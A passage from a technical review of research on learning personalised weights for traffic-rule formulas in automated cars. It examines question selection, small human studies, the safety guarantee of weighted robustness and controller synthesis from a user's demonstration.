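In tests with people, Karagulle and colleagues used $u=0.36$ and at most twelve questions. The bound then allows the chosen valuation to contradict the user on five of the twelve, which is little better than guessing. In practice, the learned valuations agreed with users on 94 per cent of the training questions, but the theorem doesn't explain why they did so much better than the bound.

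The theorem also depends on an assumption stated only in its proof, that some sampled valuation matches every answer. Suppose instead that the best valuation matches eleven of twelve answers and gives the user's actual answer to the twelfth question a probability of 0.0001. Its likelihood is then at most 0.0001. Another valuation that contradicts the user seven times at $u=0.36$ can reach a likelihood of $0.36^7$, or about 0.0008, so it ranks higher. It agrees with the best valuation on at most six questions, although the bound guarantees seven. Real users contradict themselves, so this situation is likely to arise.

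The bound applies only to how well the learner fits the user's answers to the questions it has asked. It does not affect safety, because soundness guarantees that lawful trajectories rank above unlawful ones whatever the user answers.

### Tests with virtual users

Karagulle and colleagues first tested the algorithm on virtual users. In each of 100 runs, they picked one of the sampled valuations as the user's true weights, answered every question consistently with those weights, and ran the algorithm until it reached 99 per cent confidence. They then repeated the runs with randomly chosen questions.

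| | Pedestrian | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of questions, chosen by information gain | 10 | 10 |
| Median number, chosen at random | 25.5 | 24 |
| Mean number, chosen by information gain | 18.1 | 10.4 |
| Mean number, chosen at random | 37.0 | 26.1 |
| Runs that found the true valuation, with either method | 98% | 100% |

Ten questions may be close to the minimum. Karagulle and colleagues don't report how many valuations they drew, but if they drew 1,000, as in the letter, it would take at least ten yes-or-no answers to tell them all apart, because nine answers have only 512 possible combinations and ten have 1,024. The greedy rule, which looks only one question ahead, therefore seems to need almost no extra questions here, although the known guarantees for greedy selection don't carry over to this setting once answers are noisy. Doubling the number of valuations would add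 about one question.

In the pedestrian scenario, a few very long runs pull the mean up to 18. The researchers don't explain them. Perhaps the sample contained two valuations that rank the trajectories almost identically, so hardly any question could separate them. The user would then have to keep answering questions until the rule reached 99 per cent confidence, though the choice between the two barely matters to them. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule would avoid this by setting a minimum information gain for each question and stopping as soon as no remaining question meets its minimum.

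Random questions needed about 25 answers, half of the letter's fifty, so choosing better questions explains only part of the drop from fifty to ten. The rest may reflect easier conditions, because these virtual users never made mistakes and their true weights were always in the sample. The letter also never tested whether a user needed to answer all fifty.

In the next test, the virtual user could make errors, and the learner asked at most twelve questions, with $u=0.4$. For each question the researchers drew a random threshold between 0.6 and 1. If the model's probability for the user's favoured answer was above the threshold, the virtual user gave that answer. Otherwise, the user chose between the two answers at random. The learner still found the true valuation in 96 per cent of the pedestrian runs and 97 per cent of the overtaking runs. In the worst of the remaining runs, the valuation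 it chose agreed with the true one on 89 per cent of all pedestrian pairs and 79 per cent of all overtaking pairs.

These virtual users erred almost exactly as the learner's Bradley-Terry model predicts. Their chance of a wrong answer is always 1.25 times the model's prediction, so almost all errors occur on pairs with nearly equal scores. A person can also err because they looked away, or because two trajectories with very different scores feel similar from the driver's seat.

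The most realistic test left the true valuation out of the sample, since a real user's weights will never exactly match any of those drawn. With up to twenty questions, the learner agreed with the virtual user on 95 per cent of the training questions in the pedestrian scenario and 98 per cent in the overtaking scenario. Over all 136 pairs, it agreed on 88 and 83 per cent respectively, so it put about 16 and 23 pairs in the wrong order.

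The learner stopped after 13.4 and 10.9 questions on average, well before the limit of twenty. In many runs it must therefore have assigned a probability of at least 99 per cent to a valuation that was certainly not the true one. This probability is relative to the sample, so a valuation can reach 99 per cent by fitting far better than the other candidates, even if it doesn't fit the user well. Drawing more valuations would bring the nearest one closer to the user, but twelve answers can distinguish at most 4,096 of them.

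### When the model trusts the answers too much

A small $u$ gives the best guarantee but produced the worst predictions. It caused the poor results described earlier, in which the learner matched nearly all of the error-free answers it received (up to twenty) but not the full set of pairs. Karagulle and colleagues found that the learner identified the true valuation in fewer than twelve questions when $u$ was between 0.32 and 0.46. Higher values required more questions because the learner treated each answer as weak evidence.

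They attribute the poor predictions to overfitting. If the model assumes that users almost never err, a single answer that contradicts a valuation makes its probability negligible. The remaining valuations all predict the user's answers with near certainty, so they end up almost equally probable and the choice among them is arbitrary. With a larger $u$, the probabilities also depend on the size of the score differences, which can separate valuations that predict the same answers.

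This explains why the surviving valuations look alike, but not why there are so many. The answers in this test contained no errors and the true valuation was in the sample, so trusting the answers should have helped. The learner should have asked about any pair that two surviving valuations ranked differently, because the answer would still have offered information. Twenty well-chosen answers can separate a million valuations. So many may have survived because of rounding in the software. A small $u$ requires large differences in score, and once the computer rounds a probability to exactly zero, the formula for the information gain contains the logarithm of zero.

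A stronger reason to avoid a small $u$ is that real users make mistakes. At $u=0.01$, one mistaken answer makes the true valuation at least 99 times less likely relative to a rival that assigns that answer near-certainty, and the learner has few questions left to recover. A larger $u$ helps only partly, because it limits just the smallest difference in score. The closest pair might differ by 0.58 while a clear-cut pair differs by 10, and a mistake on the clear-cut pair would count about 22,000 to one against the true valuation.

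The researchers thus settled on 0.36 for the human study as a compromise, after trials on virtual users. Repeating questions, as in the letter, could instead help set $u$ for each person. Bıyık and colleagues also let users answer "about equal", which led to fewer wrong answers in their simulations.

### Newer work on choosing questions

The number of questions varies widely across research from 2025 and 2026. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) tunes the planner of a simulated car directly. For each comparison, the passenger rides a full lap of a 2.4-kilometre track with each of two versions of the planner. The standard method became impractical with more than three settings to tune. With five, it needed about sixty comparisons, or 288 kilometres of driving, to reach a quality that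 the improved method had from the first comparison.

Theiner and colleagues achieved the improvement by using recordings of four human driving styles to answer 243 comparisons in advance. They treated these answers as less reliable than the passenger's own. The passenger in the test was a model built from a fifth style recorded on the same track, so the recordings may help less for a real passenger with unusual tastes. A method that learns weighted formulas could do something similar by replacing the equal starting probabilities in step 2 with ones based on earlier users.

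Theiner and colleagues used sixty comparisons for five settings, while ten were enough for Karagulle and colleagues' formula, which has many more weights. This is because Theiner and colleagues search a continuous range of settings for the best drive, whereas Karagulle and colleagues' algorithm only has to pick one set of weights from a finite sample to rank seventeen fixed trajectories.

The number of answers needed depends just as much on the test pairs. In a simulation unrelated to driving, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that reducing the error to 10 per cent took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by information gain and 413 with a third rule. On test pairs with clearer differences, the third rule needed about 50. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) describes numerical tests in which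 twenty comparisons, chosen for uncertainty and variety, produced a controller that performed nearly as well as one trained on 280.

Volume removal is also still used. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, use a rule of this kind to select pairs of completed drives, and infer the answers from simulated passengers' emotions. They exclude pairs whose measured features are practically identical, which removes the worst case, but very similar drives can still be paired. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots in general, instead focuses information gain on the features whose importance is still uncertain. For a traffic rule, this could mean asking only about the parts whose weights are still uncertain after the earlier answers.

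### One scenario at a time

The limit of about a dozen questions applies to a single driving scenario. The formula for overtaking has different parts from the formula for a pedestrian crossing, so its weights have to be learned separately. In the simulator, a participant needed up to twenty minutes per scenario. Ten scenarios would take about 120 questions, more than the fifty that already seemed too many, and up to three hours and twenty minutes. Karagulle and colleagues say it is an open problem how to learn from a few significant scenarios and apply the result to others. They suggest that driving scenarios share patterns that would make this possible, but they haven't tested whether a user who likes a wide margin at a crosswalk also wants one when overtaking.

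## What do human studies show about capturing preferences and preserving safety?

Karagulle and colleagues tested weighted formulas in two human studies. In the 2024 letter, eight participants judged a fixed set of simulated trajectories. In the 2024 conference paper, eleven participants sat in a driving simulator while the learning algorithm chose the questions. Both studies measured how well the learned weights predict a person's choices, but only the letter compared the method with other learning methods.

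### Eight people and fifty pairs

The first study had eight participants, six men and two women, aged 25 to 35. For each scenario, Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 rule-satisfying trajectories and combined them into 50 pairs. They used only pairs whose trajectories differed enough for a viewer to notice, based on a threshold they set by hand. The results therefore apply to visibly different trajectories, and any learner would probably do worse on pairs that look more alike.

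The researchers compared random sampling with two standard learners, which both use the six features described earlier (five for fluctuations in the recorded quantities and one for the unweighted robustness). One is the Bradley-Terry learner. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary between two classes of data. The researchers subtracted one trajectory's features from the other's and trained the SVM to tell from the difference which of the two the user had picked. Each learner trained on 35 of a person's answers and predicted the other 15, over ten random splits. The table shows the average agreement in per cent:

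| Learner | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula (random sampling) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| SVM | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

On the stop-sign test pairs, the three learners are almost equally accurate. Out of fifteen questions, the formula correctly predicts an average of a fifth of a question more than the Bradley-Terry learner and a twentieth more than the SVM. In the pedestrian scenario, it leads both by a little less than half a question, or about three percentage points. The letter gives no margins of error. The ten splits reuse the same answers, so the eight participants supplied only 400 different answers per scenario. Even if all 400 were independent, an average accuracy of 77 per cent would have a standard error of about two points. The differences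 between learners are probably more precise than that, because all three predict the same answers, but one or two participants could still account for the three-point lead.

The features may also have put the two standard learners at a disadvantage. The five features measure how quickly the signals fluctuate, so they carry little information about when the car braked or how far from the line it stopped, whereas the formula has a weight for every moment. A Bradley-Terry learner with features such as stopping distance and hardest braking would have been a stronger baseline.

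It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from personalisation. The letter plots how well the unweighted rule predicts four participants' answers and concludes that learned weights do better, but its averages over all eight participants omit the unweighted rule. In the pedestrian scenario, every learner did about as well on new pairs as on the training pairs, so the preferences there must have been easy to learn. Perhaps most participants preferred the car to keep further from the pedestrian. Training one model on seven participants and testing it on the eighth would show how much of the 91.4 per cent a single setting for everyone could achieve.

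### When people contradict themselves

All the learners did worse on the stop-sign test pairs for participants who changed their answers to the repeated questions more often. Contradictory training answers pull the weights in the wrong direction, and even perfect weights can't predict a test answer that the person might reverse on another day.

A simple model shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a person has a settled preference on every pair but reports it only with probability $q$, independently each time. The two answers to a repeated question then match with probability

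$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

If $q$ is 0.9, the person repeats 82 per cent of their answers, and no learner can predict more than 90 per cent of them on average. If $q$ is 0.8, these figures fall to 68 and 80 per cent.

The 77 per cent at the stop sign could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it. The letter reports the consistency of only four of the eight participants, so we can't calculate the average ceiling. The researchers also didn't repeat the pedestrian questions. The 14-point gap between the two scenarios may mean that people answered more consistently when a pedestrian was present, but it may also reflect the stop-sign formula, in which, as explained earlier, the weights have little effect.

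### A hundred violations at the stop sign

For one participant, Karagulle and colleagues also tested whether each learner ranks lawful driving above unlawful driving. They simulated violations at the stop sign and paired them with lawful trajectories, which gave a hundred mixed pairs. First they trained the learners on the participant's fifty lawful pairs alone and tested them on all the mixed pairs. Then they moved fifty mixed pairs into the training data, with the lawful trajectory marked as preferred, and tested the learners on the other fifty. The table shows how often each learner chose the lawful trajectory:

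| Learner | Trained on lawful pairs only | Trained on lawful and mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry | 40% | 87% |
| SVM | 31% | 100% |

(No whole number of correct answers out of fifty gives 87 per cent, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

The SVM picked the lawful trajectory 31 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. This suggests a systematic error, perhaps the one described earlier, in which a preference for short stops becomes a preference for not stopping at all.

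Training on fifty examples of violations removed most of these errors. However, the same simulator produced the violations for training and testing, and Karagulle and colleagues warn that simulated violations may not be realistic. Even for violations from this simulator, finding no errors in fifty pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The weighted formula's 100 per cent follows from soundness and is not an empirical finding, so untrained, random weights would have achieved the same result. Testing more participants could not have changed it, and a lower figure would have meant there was a mistake in the software.

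The researchers themselves marked the lawful trajectory in each mixed pair as the correct choice, so the table measures agreement with the rule, not with the participant's preference.

### A simpler way to reach 100 per cent

In this comparison, one learner has the rule built in and the other two treat it as one feature among six. Karagulle and colleagues did not test a fairer baseline, which would first discard every trajectory with negative robustness and then rank the rest with the Bradley-Terry model or the SVM. This baseline would also choose the lawful trajectory in every pair where only one is lawful, whether or not the training data contained violations. It would need no additional information, because both existing baselines already compute the unweighted robustness as their sixth feature, and the filter would only have to check whether that value is negative.

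The filter would not change how the baselines rank lawful trajectories, so they would keep their test agreement of 75.7 and 76.7 per cent at the stop sign and 88.4 and 88.7 per cent at the crosswalk. All the learners would then be equally safe, with only small differences in agreement. A filtered learner could also represent lawful preferences that positive weights can't, such as pulling right up to the line, because it can reward a small margin.

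If every available trajectory breaks a rule, the filter leaves nothing to choose from, whereas a weighted formula still ranks the violations. A designer could fix the filter by using plain robustness to rank the violations in such cases. Both approaches need a correct formula, because neither will reject a manoeuvre that the formula wrongly permits.

Karagulle and colleagues reply that a controller can also use a weighted formula, while they consider it unclear how one could use the models that generic preference learners produce. A filter works on a list of finished trajectories, but a car has to construct its trajectory. A controller can construct one by maximising the weighted robustness of the formula that contains the rules.

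This argument is strong against the SVM, which compares two trajectories at a time. It may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so it gives the controller no single quantity to maximise. The argument is weaker against the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every trajectory a score. A controller could maximise that score and treat the unweighted formula as a constraint. The frequency features would make this awkward, but a designer could choose simpler ones. The letter tests neither kind of controller, and the later evidence from people is a pilot with four participants. The advantage is therefore plausible but does not make up for the missing baseline in a test of ranking.

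### Eleven people in a simulator

In the second study, Karagulle and colleagues put eleven people, five women and six men with an average age of just under 30, in the driver's seat of a simulator with a 250-degree projection. Professional racing drivers had recorded the seventeen trajectories for each scenario, following only simple instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious". The simulator's platform moved for the racing drivers but stayed still for the participants, so they could see the car brake and accelerate but not feel it. Two conditions in the pedestrian formula concern how braking and acceleration feel.

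Participants watched the two trajectories in each question one after the other and could replay them as often as they liked. After at most twelve training questions, the learner picked the most likely weights and ranked all seventeen trajectories. Each participant then answered three validation questions, which compared the top-ranked trajectory with the lowest-ranked, the median and a randomly chosen one. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

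The learned weights matched 94 per cent of the training answers and 79 per cent of the validation answers. The validation figure was 86 per cent where the learner had reached its 99 per cent confidence threshold.

The 94 per cent is weak evidence, because the learner chose the weights after seeing those answers. If a person chose each of the twelve answers by tossing a coin, and the learner had a thousand valuations that predicted answers independently, the chance that at least one valuation matched eleven or more answers would be about 96 per cent. The chance would be lower with real valuations, whose predictions overlap because they share a formula, but a good fit to twelve answers still doesn't establish that the learner has found a preference.

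The validation answers are a better test. Only one breakdown of the 21 cases fits all the percentages in the paper:

| Learner's confidence | Cases | All three predicted | Two predicted | One predicted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 44 of 51 (86%) |
| below 99% | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| all | 21 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 50 of 63 (79%) |

Random guessing would have correctly predicted about 31 of the 63 answers, so the learner clearly picked up something about people's preferences, though how much is less certain. Treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the true margin is probably wider because each person gave several answers.

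In the four cases with low confidence, the learner predicted half the answers correctly, no better than guessing. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that higher confidence can mean better predictions. This pattern rests on only four cases, but if it holds up, a car could give the driver more questions or keep its standard settings when confidence stays low. A perfect fit to the training answers was also a useful but unreliable sign of good predictions. Eight of the eleven cases with a perfect fit also had perfect validation results, compared with four of the other ten.

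The paper also reports agreement above 80 per cent "in training and validation sets" for 16 of the 21 cases. With three validation questions, agreement above 80 per cent requires all three answers to match, which happened in only twelve cases. The figure must therefore combine training and validation answers. Because there were up to twelve training answers for every three validation answers, it mostly reflects how well the weights fit the training answers.

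### Three questions about one trajectory

The validation questions make sense for a car that will drive in the top-ranked style. But they don't test the order of the other sixteen trajectories, and the comparison between the highest and the lowest is likely to be easy. The three questions are also closely related, so if the learner ranks a trajectory first that the participant dislikes, it may get all three wrong.

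A popular favourite could have a similar effect in the other direction. If nearly everyone likes the same smooth overtaking manoeuvre, a learner that always ranks it first will do well without learning anything about the individual. Karagulle and colleagues didn't compare their participants' results with such a fixed favourite or with another learner, so chance is the only benchmark for the 79 per cent. That figure also isn't comparable with the 77.0 and 91.4 per cent from the first study, which used different questions and formulas.

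The learned rankings differed between people. In the pedestrian scenario, trajectory 0 ranked second and trajectory 2 eleventh for Participant 3, while trajectory 0 ranked thirteenth and trajectory 2 fifth for Participant 6. The researchers note that the two trajectories look similar and see the different rankings as evidence that temporal logic can capture more than overall similarity does. But the learner inferred these rankings, and none of the six participants in the question logs was asked to compare the two trajectories directly. Many valuations can fit twelve answers, so part of the difference may be arbitrary.

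The logs fit the idea that information gain favours questions people can answer. The learner showed three of the six participants the pair of trajectories 2 and 10, always in the first half of the session. The recorded measurements of these two trajectories differ about twice as much as those of trajectories 0 and 2. The researchers had expected people who replayed clips often to be hesitant and harder to predict, but they found no clear link. Participant 7 asked for no replays and Participant 11 asked for five, yet the learner predicted every answer from both.

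Karagulle and colleagues give another example to show that the ranking responds to danger. Trajectory 14 ranked fourth for Participant 11, but adding a little random noise to its measurements made it violate the formula, so it fell to last. They present this as an advantage of using logic.

It may also reveal a problem with the formula, which requires the speed to be exactly zero for a moment. If the noise affects the speed, almost any lawful stop will fail this condition, however safe the stop is. A real car's speed sensor is noisy too, so the formula would need some tolerance before a car could use it.

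### Do people want an automated car to break the rules?

Participants in both studies judged only lawful trajectories, so neither study measured how often people prefer a violation. Yet the letter uses drivers' preference for rolling stops to justify its whole approach.

This number determines how much the safety guarantee reduces agreement with users' choices. If users pick the unlawful trajectory in a fifth of mixed pairs, the weighted formula will agree with them on 80 per cent of those pairs, and learning cannot raise that figure. Researchers could measure this number by showing people a few mixed pairs and leaving the answers out of the training data.

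Surveys of ordinary driving suggest that speeding would be the most common conflict between drivers' preferences and traffic rules. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), an American research organisation, found that many drivers judge speeding by traffic flow, road conditions, and their own and their car's abilities, as well as the posted limit. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details ‘Growing Acceptance’ of Speeding* reports that three in ten drivers in this survey agreed that "no one actually drives the speed limit". Nearly half believed that keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying the limit, and many considered 10 mph over the limit acceptable.

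The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed people about technology that warns drivers or holds them back when they speed. Only a quarter to a third of respondents said it would be acceptable for the system to step in at 1 to 2 mph over the limit, while majorities accepted this at 10 mph over. This suggests that, for a learner with guaranteed rules, the number the designer enters as the speed limit could affect users' satisfaction more than any learned weight.

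Both surveys concern people who drive themselves, so their answers may not apply to automated cars. Basu and colleagues' participants, for instance, preferred a more defensive style as passengers than they used as drivers.

More direct evidence comes from people who already use driver assistance. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes drivers who switched the automation off to exceed the speed limit. One said that Tesla's Autopilot would not speed up to pass another car, so the driver had to take over. Another felt that driving at 80 mph in Arizona already put them in other people's way. These are individual reports, so they can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

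Human studies complicate the argument that people will switch off a personalised car less often. Some people switch the system off because it keeps to the speed limit, and no choice of lawful weights will satisfy them. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) warned that passengers who feel unsafe or uncomfortable may intervene and create a risky situation. Lawful personalisation could help with that discomfort.

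People may also want different things from a car when they are outside it. Golchoubian and Lashgarian Azad (2025), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people about an automated golf cart moving among pedestrians. Although the setting had no lanes or other road structure, respondents expected the cart to follow common traffic rules when it met a group of pedestrians. The survey measured how safe people thought each behaviour was, and there is little reason to want anything besides safety from a slow cart in a crowd. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a commuter wants on a motorway, but they do show that people other than the user have preferences about how the vehicle behaves.

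In *Drive My Way* (2026), a simulated car received conservative, neutral or aggressive instructions, and the aggressive ones produced higher speeds and shorter following distances. Evaluators watched clips of the car and judged whether each clip matched the requested style. They did not choose which style they would want to ride in or judge whether the driving was legal.

The method in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) could provide better data. The driving function learns from driver interventions and adjusts its speed at the places where they occur. Counting the interventions that push the car over the speed limit would measure drivers' preference for speeding during real use. The system would also need a fixed bound on what it learns, or it would learn to speed.

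By contrast, an automated car's speed is poor evidence of what its user wants. In August 2026, police in the town of Parker stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed Full Self-Driving. According to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*, Tesla had a month earlier removed the setting that let drivers cap the car's speed above the limit. The driver may have been making excuses, but the police could not have inferred his preferred speed from the car's speed.

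### Preferences depend on what people believe about the car

Comparisons can also be hard to interpret because drivers consider their car's abilities, as the AAA Foundation found. Someone who rejects a brisk overtaking manoeuvre may dislike brisk driving in general, or may just doubt that this car can do it safely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour.

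Their model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model but uses a different score for a trajectory:

$$u=\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $A^{\text{belief}}$ measures how good the car's action $a_t$ is in situation $s_t$ compared with what the car would normally do there, assuming that the car will afterwards drive as well as the person believes it can. Two people with the same tastes but different beliefs about the car can therefore give opposite answers to the same question. The factor $\gamma$ can give later moments less weight, and $\alpha$ sets how decisive the person is.

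To test whether beliefs affect real answers, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed traffic laws and successfully overtook a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared fifteen pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed lawful driving on the same route, but one car drove more cautiously and the other saved time in a way that would be risky if it made a mistake.

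The analysis covered 138 people, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the competent drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

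The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. This removes careless answers but could also distort the comparison, since the crash video may have changed how confident people felt as well as what they preferred. The experiment therefore moderately supports the claim that beliefs shape preferences, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for people who have used a car for months.

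The study also can't show whether people like violations. To check attention, the researchers had participants compare a normal drive with one that ran a red light, and another normal drive with one that hit a guardrail. They excluded everyone who did not strongly prefer the normal drives with extreme confidence. Quality checks removed 113 of the 259 participants. Most of them were probably careless or unsure, but anyone who honestly preferred running the red light would have been removed too.

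Wrong beliefs about a system's abilities can also harm what it learns. In a separate simulation, an agent had to cross a grid where the short route passed cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, answers that assumed perfect control trained it to walk near the cliffs, and it did worse than with answers based on its true abilities. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, assuming perfect control gave the better result.

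Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of what a system can do before asking for their preferences. A carmaker could let new owners ride in the car for a while before asking for theirs. Repeating some questions later would also make sense, because weights learned from a nervous new owner may no longer fit once that person trusts the car. Soundness would hold throughout, but the agreement figures in both studies by Karagulle and colleagues come from people who were new to the system.

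## How does a learned formula drive the car, and how far does the guarantee reach?

In both human studies, the learner ranked existing trajectories. A car on the road must instead compute steering, throttle and brake commands that produce a good trajectory. Engineers call this step controller synthesis when the goal is expressed as a formula. With a learned formula, the solver searches for the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness.

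### From a score to a trajectory

The solver also needs a model of the vehicle. In its simplest form, the model is a rule $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, which computes the car's next state (position, speed and heading) from its present state and the control inputs (acceleration and steering angle). The synthesis problem is then

$$\max_{u}\ r(s,\phi_{w^*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\ \text{ at every moment}$$

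where $w^*$ is the learned weight valuation and $s$ is the trajectory that the inputs $u$ produce.

Karagulle and colleagues built their 2024 method, 4C ("custom-and-correct-by-construction controller"), on this problem. Its central proposition is that if the modelled vehicle can produce at least one trajectory that strictly satisfies the formula, meaning one with positive robustness, then the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness also satisfies the formula. This follows from soundness, since the strictly satisfying trajectory has a positive weighted score and the highest score must therefore be positive too.

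Because of the word "strictly", the proposition doesn't cover the stop-sign rule in its original form. That rule demands a speed of exactly zero, so, as explained earlier, its robustness is never positive. The formula in the 4C experiments avoids this problem because it doesn't require the car to stop.

The proposition also assumes that the solver finds the true maximum. In practice, any trajectory with a positive score is enough, because it satisfies the formula even if a better one exists. A solver that runs out of time can check whether its best score so far is positive.

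Once the weights are known, the formula no longer contains the products of unknowns that made learning hard, so 4C can use existing software to turn it into linear constraints with whole-number variables. If the vehicle model is also linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program. Earlier work by Mehdipour and colleagues kept a non-linear vehicle model and used gradients. Their simulated vehicle had to visit one of two equally convenient regions, and it went to the one with the larger weight. The computation took about 1.2 seconds on a Mac, but here too gradients don't guarantee the best solution.

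The formula doesn't describe the vehicle, which appears only in the constraints. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the learned score as independent of any specific agent or environment. In principle, a user could transfer their weights to a new car, and the carmaker would only have to replace the vehicle model.

### Why the best-scoring trajectory looks strange

Maximising the score alone produces odd driving. In the 4C simulations, a car approached an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the street. In the highest-scoring trajectories, the car slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to get as far from her as possible. The rule required a distance of only two metres, but every additional metre raised the score.

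This problem did not show up in the ranking studies. In the simulator study, for example, professional drivers had recorded all the trajectories, so even an odd choice was one that someone had driven. A solver, by contrast, can produce any trajectory the vehicle model allows.

The minimum in the score makes this problem worse. If the closest approach to the pedestrian determines the score, then at every other moment the car can weave within its lane or speed up and slow down without lowering the score, provided no other weighted margin becomes smaller than the one at that approach. Many trajectories then tie for the highest score, and the solver may return any of them.

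The formula's comfort conditions don't help much. They require an acceleration of at most 10 metres per second squared and a jerk of at most 30 metres per second cubed, which everyday driving satisfies easily. As printed, they set only upper limits, so harder braking, which makes the acceleration more negative, increases the margin by which the acceleration condition is met. If a user's weights made this condition decisive, the car would be rewarded for braking.

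Designers could add rules about steering and lane position by hand. Karagulle and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and that experts may overlook something.

### Adding a recording of the user's driving

4C instead fills the gaps with the user's own demonstration of the same scenario. Copying was a poor way to learn what a passenger wants, but here the recording mainly supplies the natural steering and timing that the formula leaves open. The new problem is

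$$\min_{u}\ J(x,\bar{x})-\lambda\, r(s,\phi_{w^*})\quad\text{subject to the vehicle model and}\quad r(s,\phi)>0$$

Here $J$ measures how far the planned trajectory $x$ departs from the demonstration $\bar{x}$, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the learned preferences. The last constraint requires positive robustness, so the plan must satisfy the formula even if the demonstration does not.

$J$ adds up the differences from the demonstration at every time step. A difference of one metre along the road adds 0.2, one metre sideways 0.4, one metre per second of speed 0.05 and one radian of heading 0.5. With ten time steps per second, driving one metre to the side of the demonstration for ten seconds adds 40 to $J$. The solver accepts this deviation if it raises the weighted robustness by more than 0.4 at $\lambda=100$, or by more than 0.04 at $\lambda=1{,}000$.

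The same $\lambda$ can therefore have different effects for different users. $J$ sums over all moments, while the robustness comes from a single moment, so a longer recording pulls the car more strongly towards the demonstration. Doubling the outermost weights leaves every ranking unchanged, but in this objective it has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. The learning algorithm sets the scale of these weights from the two trajectories with the closest scores, which has little to do with how much a person cares about being driven the way they prefer.

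### Simulations with lawful and unlawful demonstrations

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with three weight valuations. In the first, all weights were 1. They learned the second from the answers of a virtual user with randomly chosen weights, and the third from a virtual user who always gave the opposite answer.

The researchers began with a demonstration that satisfied the formula. With $\lambda=0$, the preferences have no influence, so all three valuations gave the same trajectory. It differed slightly from the demonstration, which the researchers attribute to differences between the two vehicle models. As $\lambda$ rose to 100 and then 1,000, the trajectories moved further from the demonstration. In the demonstration, the car ended its drive before reaching the pedestrian, but with the third valuation it passed through the intersection before she arrived. The researchers see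 this as evidence of how much freedom the rule leaves. It also means a user who recorded themselves waiting could get a car that goes first.

In the second test, the demonstration came closer to the pedestrian than the required two metres. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the planned trajectories satisfied the formula under all three valuations. The constraint guarantees this whenever the solver finds a solution, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. A run with $\lambda=0$ would have been more informative because it would have shown how little 4C has to change an unlawful demonstration to make it lawful.

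### The pilot with four people

Four people then tried the whole procedure on a simulator with a monitor, a steering wheel and pedals. They recorded several drives, discarded those they disliked and answered up to twenty comparison questions. The software picked the remaining recording that scored highest under the learned weights and generated two trajectories from it, one with $\lambda=100$ and one with $\lambda=1$. A simple tracking controller drove the simulated car along both trajectories and the recording. The participants compared these drives without knowing which was which.

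Three of the four participants preferred the trajectory with $\lambda=100$ to the one with $\lambda=1$, which they found unnatural. Three also preferred their own recording, which seemed smoother, to the trajectory with $\lambda=100$. If all four had chosen at random, at least three would have picked a given option 31 per cent of the time, so neither result is distinguishable from chance. The researchers deliberately kept the group small and warn against broad conclusions.

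The first result is also puzzling because a smaller $\lambda$ keeps the car closer to the recording, so the trajectory with $\lambda=1$ should have looked more like the drive that most participants liked best. The researchers may have generated this trajectory without the demonstration and described it wrongly in the paper. The result would then fit their conclusion that demonstrations make the driving more natural.

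Neither comparison tests whether the weights captured any participant's preferences. That would have required participants to compare their own trajectory with one generated from equal weights or another participant's weights.

The researchers offer a plausible explanation for the second result. The planner used a simplified vehicle model, so the simulated car could not follow the plan exactly and moved jerkily, while the recordings came from the simulator's own vehicles and replayed smoothly. The pilot's results may therefore reflect how well the car followed the plan more than the preferences.

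### Ranking, planning and driving

The word "guarantee" covers three different claims, each of which needs more assumptions than the one before:

| Layer | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | No rule-violating trajectory scores higher than a rule-satisfying one | Strictly positive weights and a formula that states the traffic rules correctly and completely |
| Planned trajectory | The computed trajectory satisfies the formula | A trajectory that strictly satisfies the formula exists, and the solver finds one |
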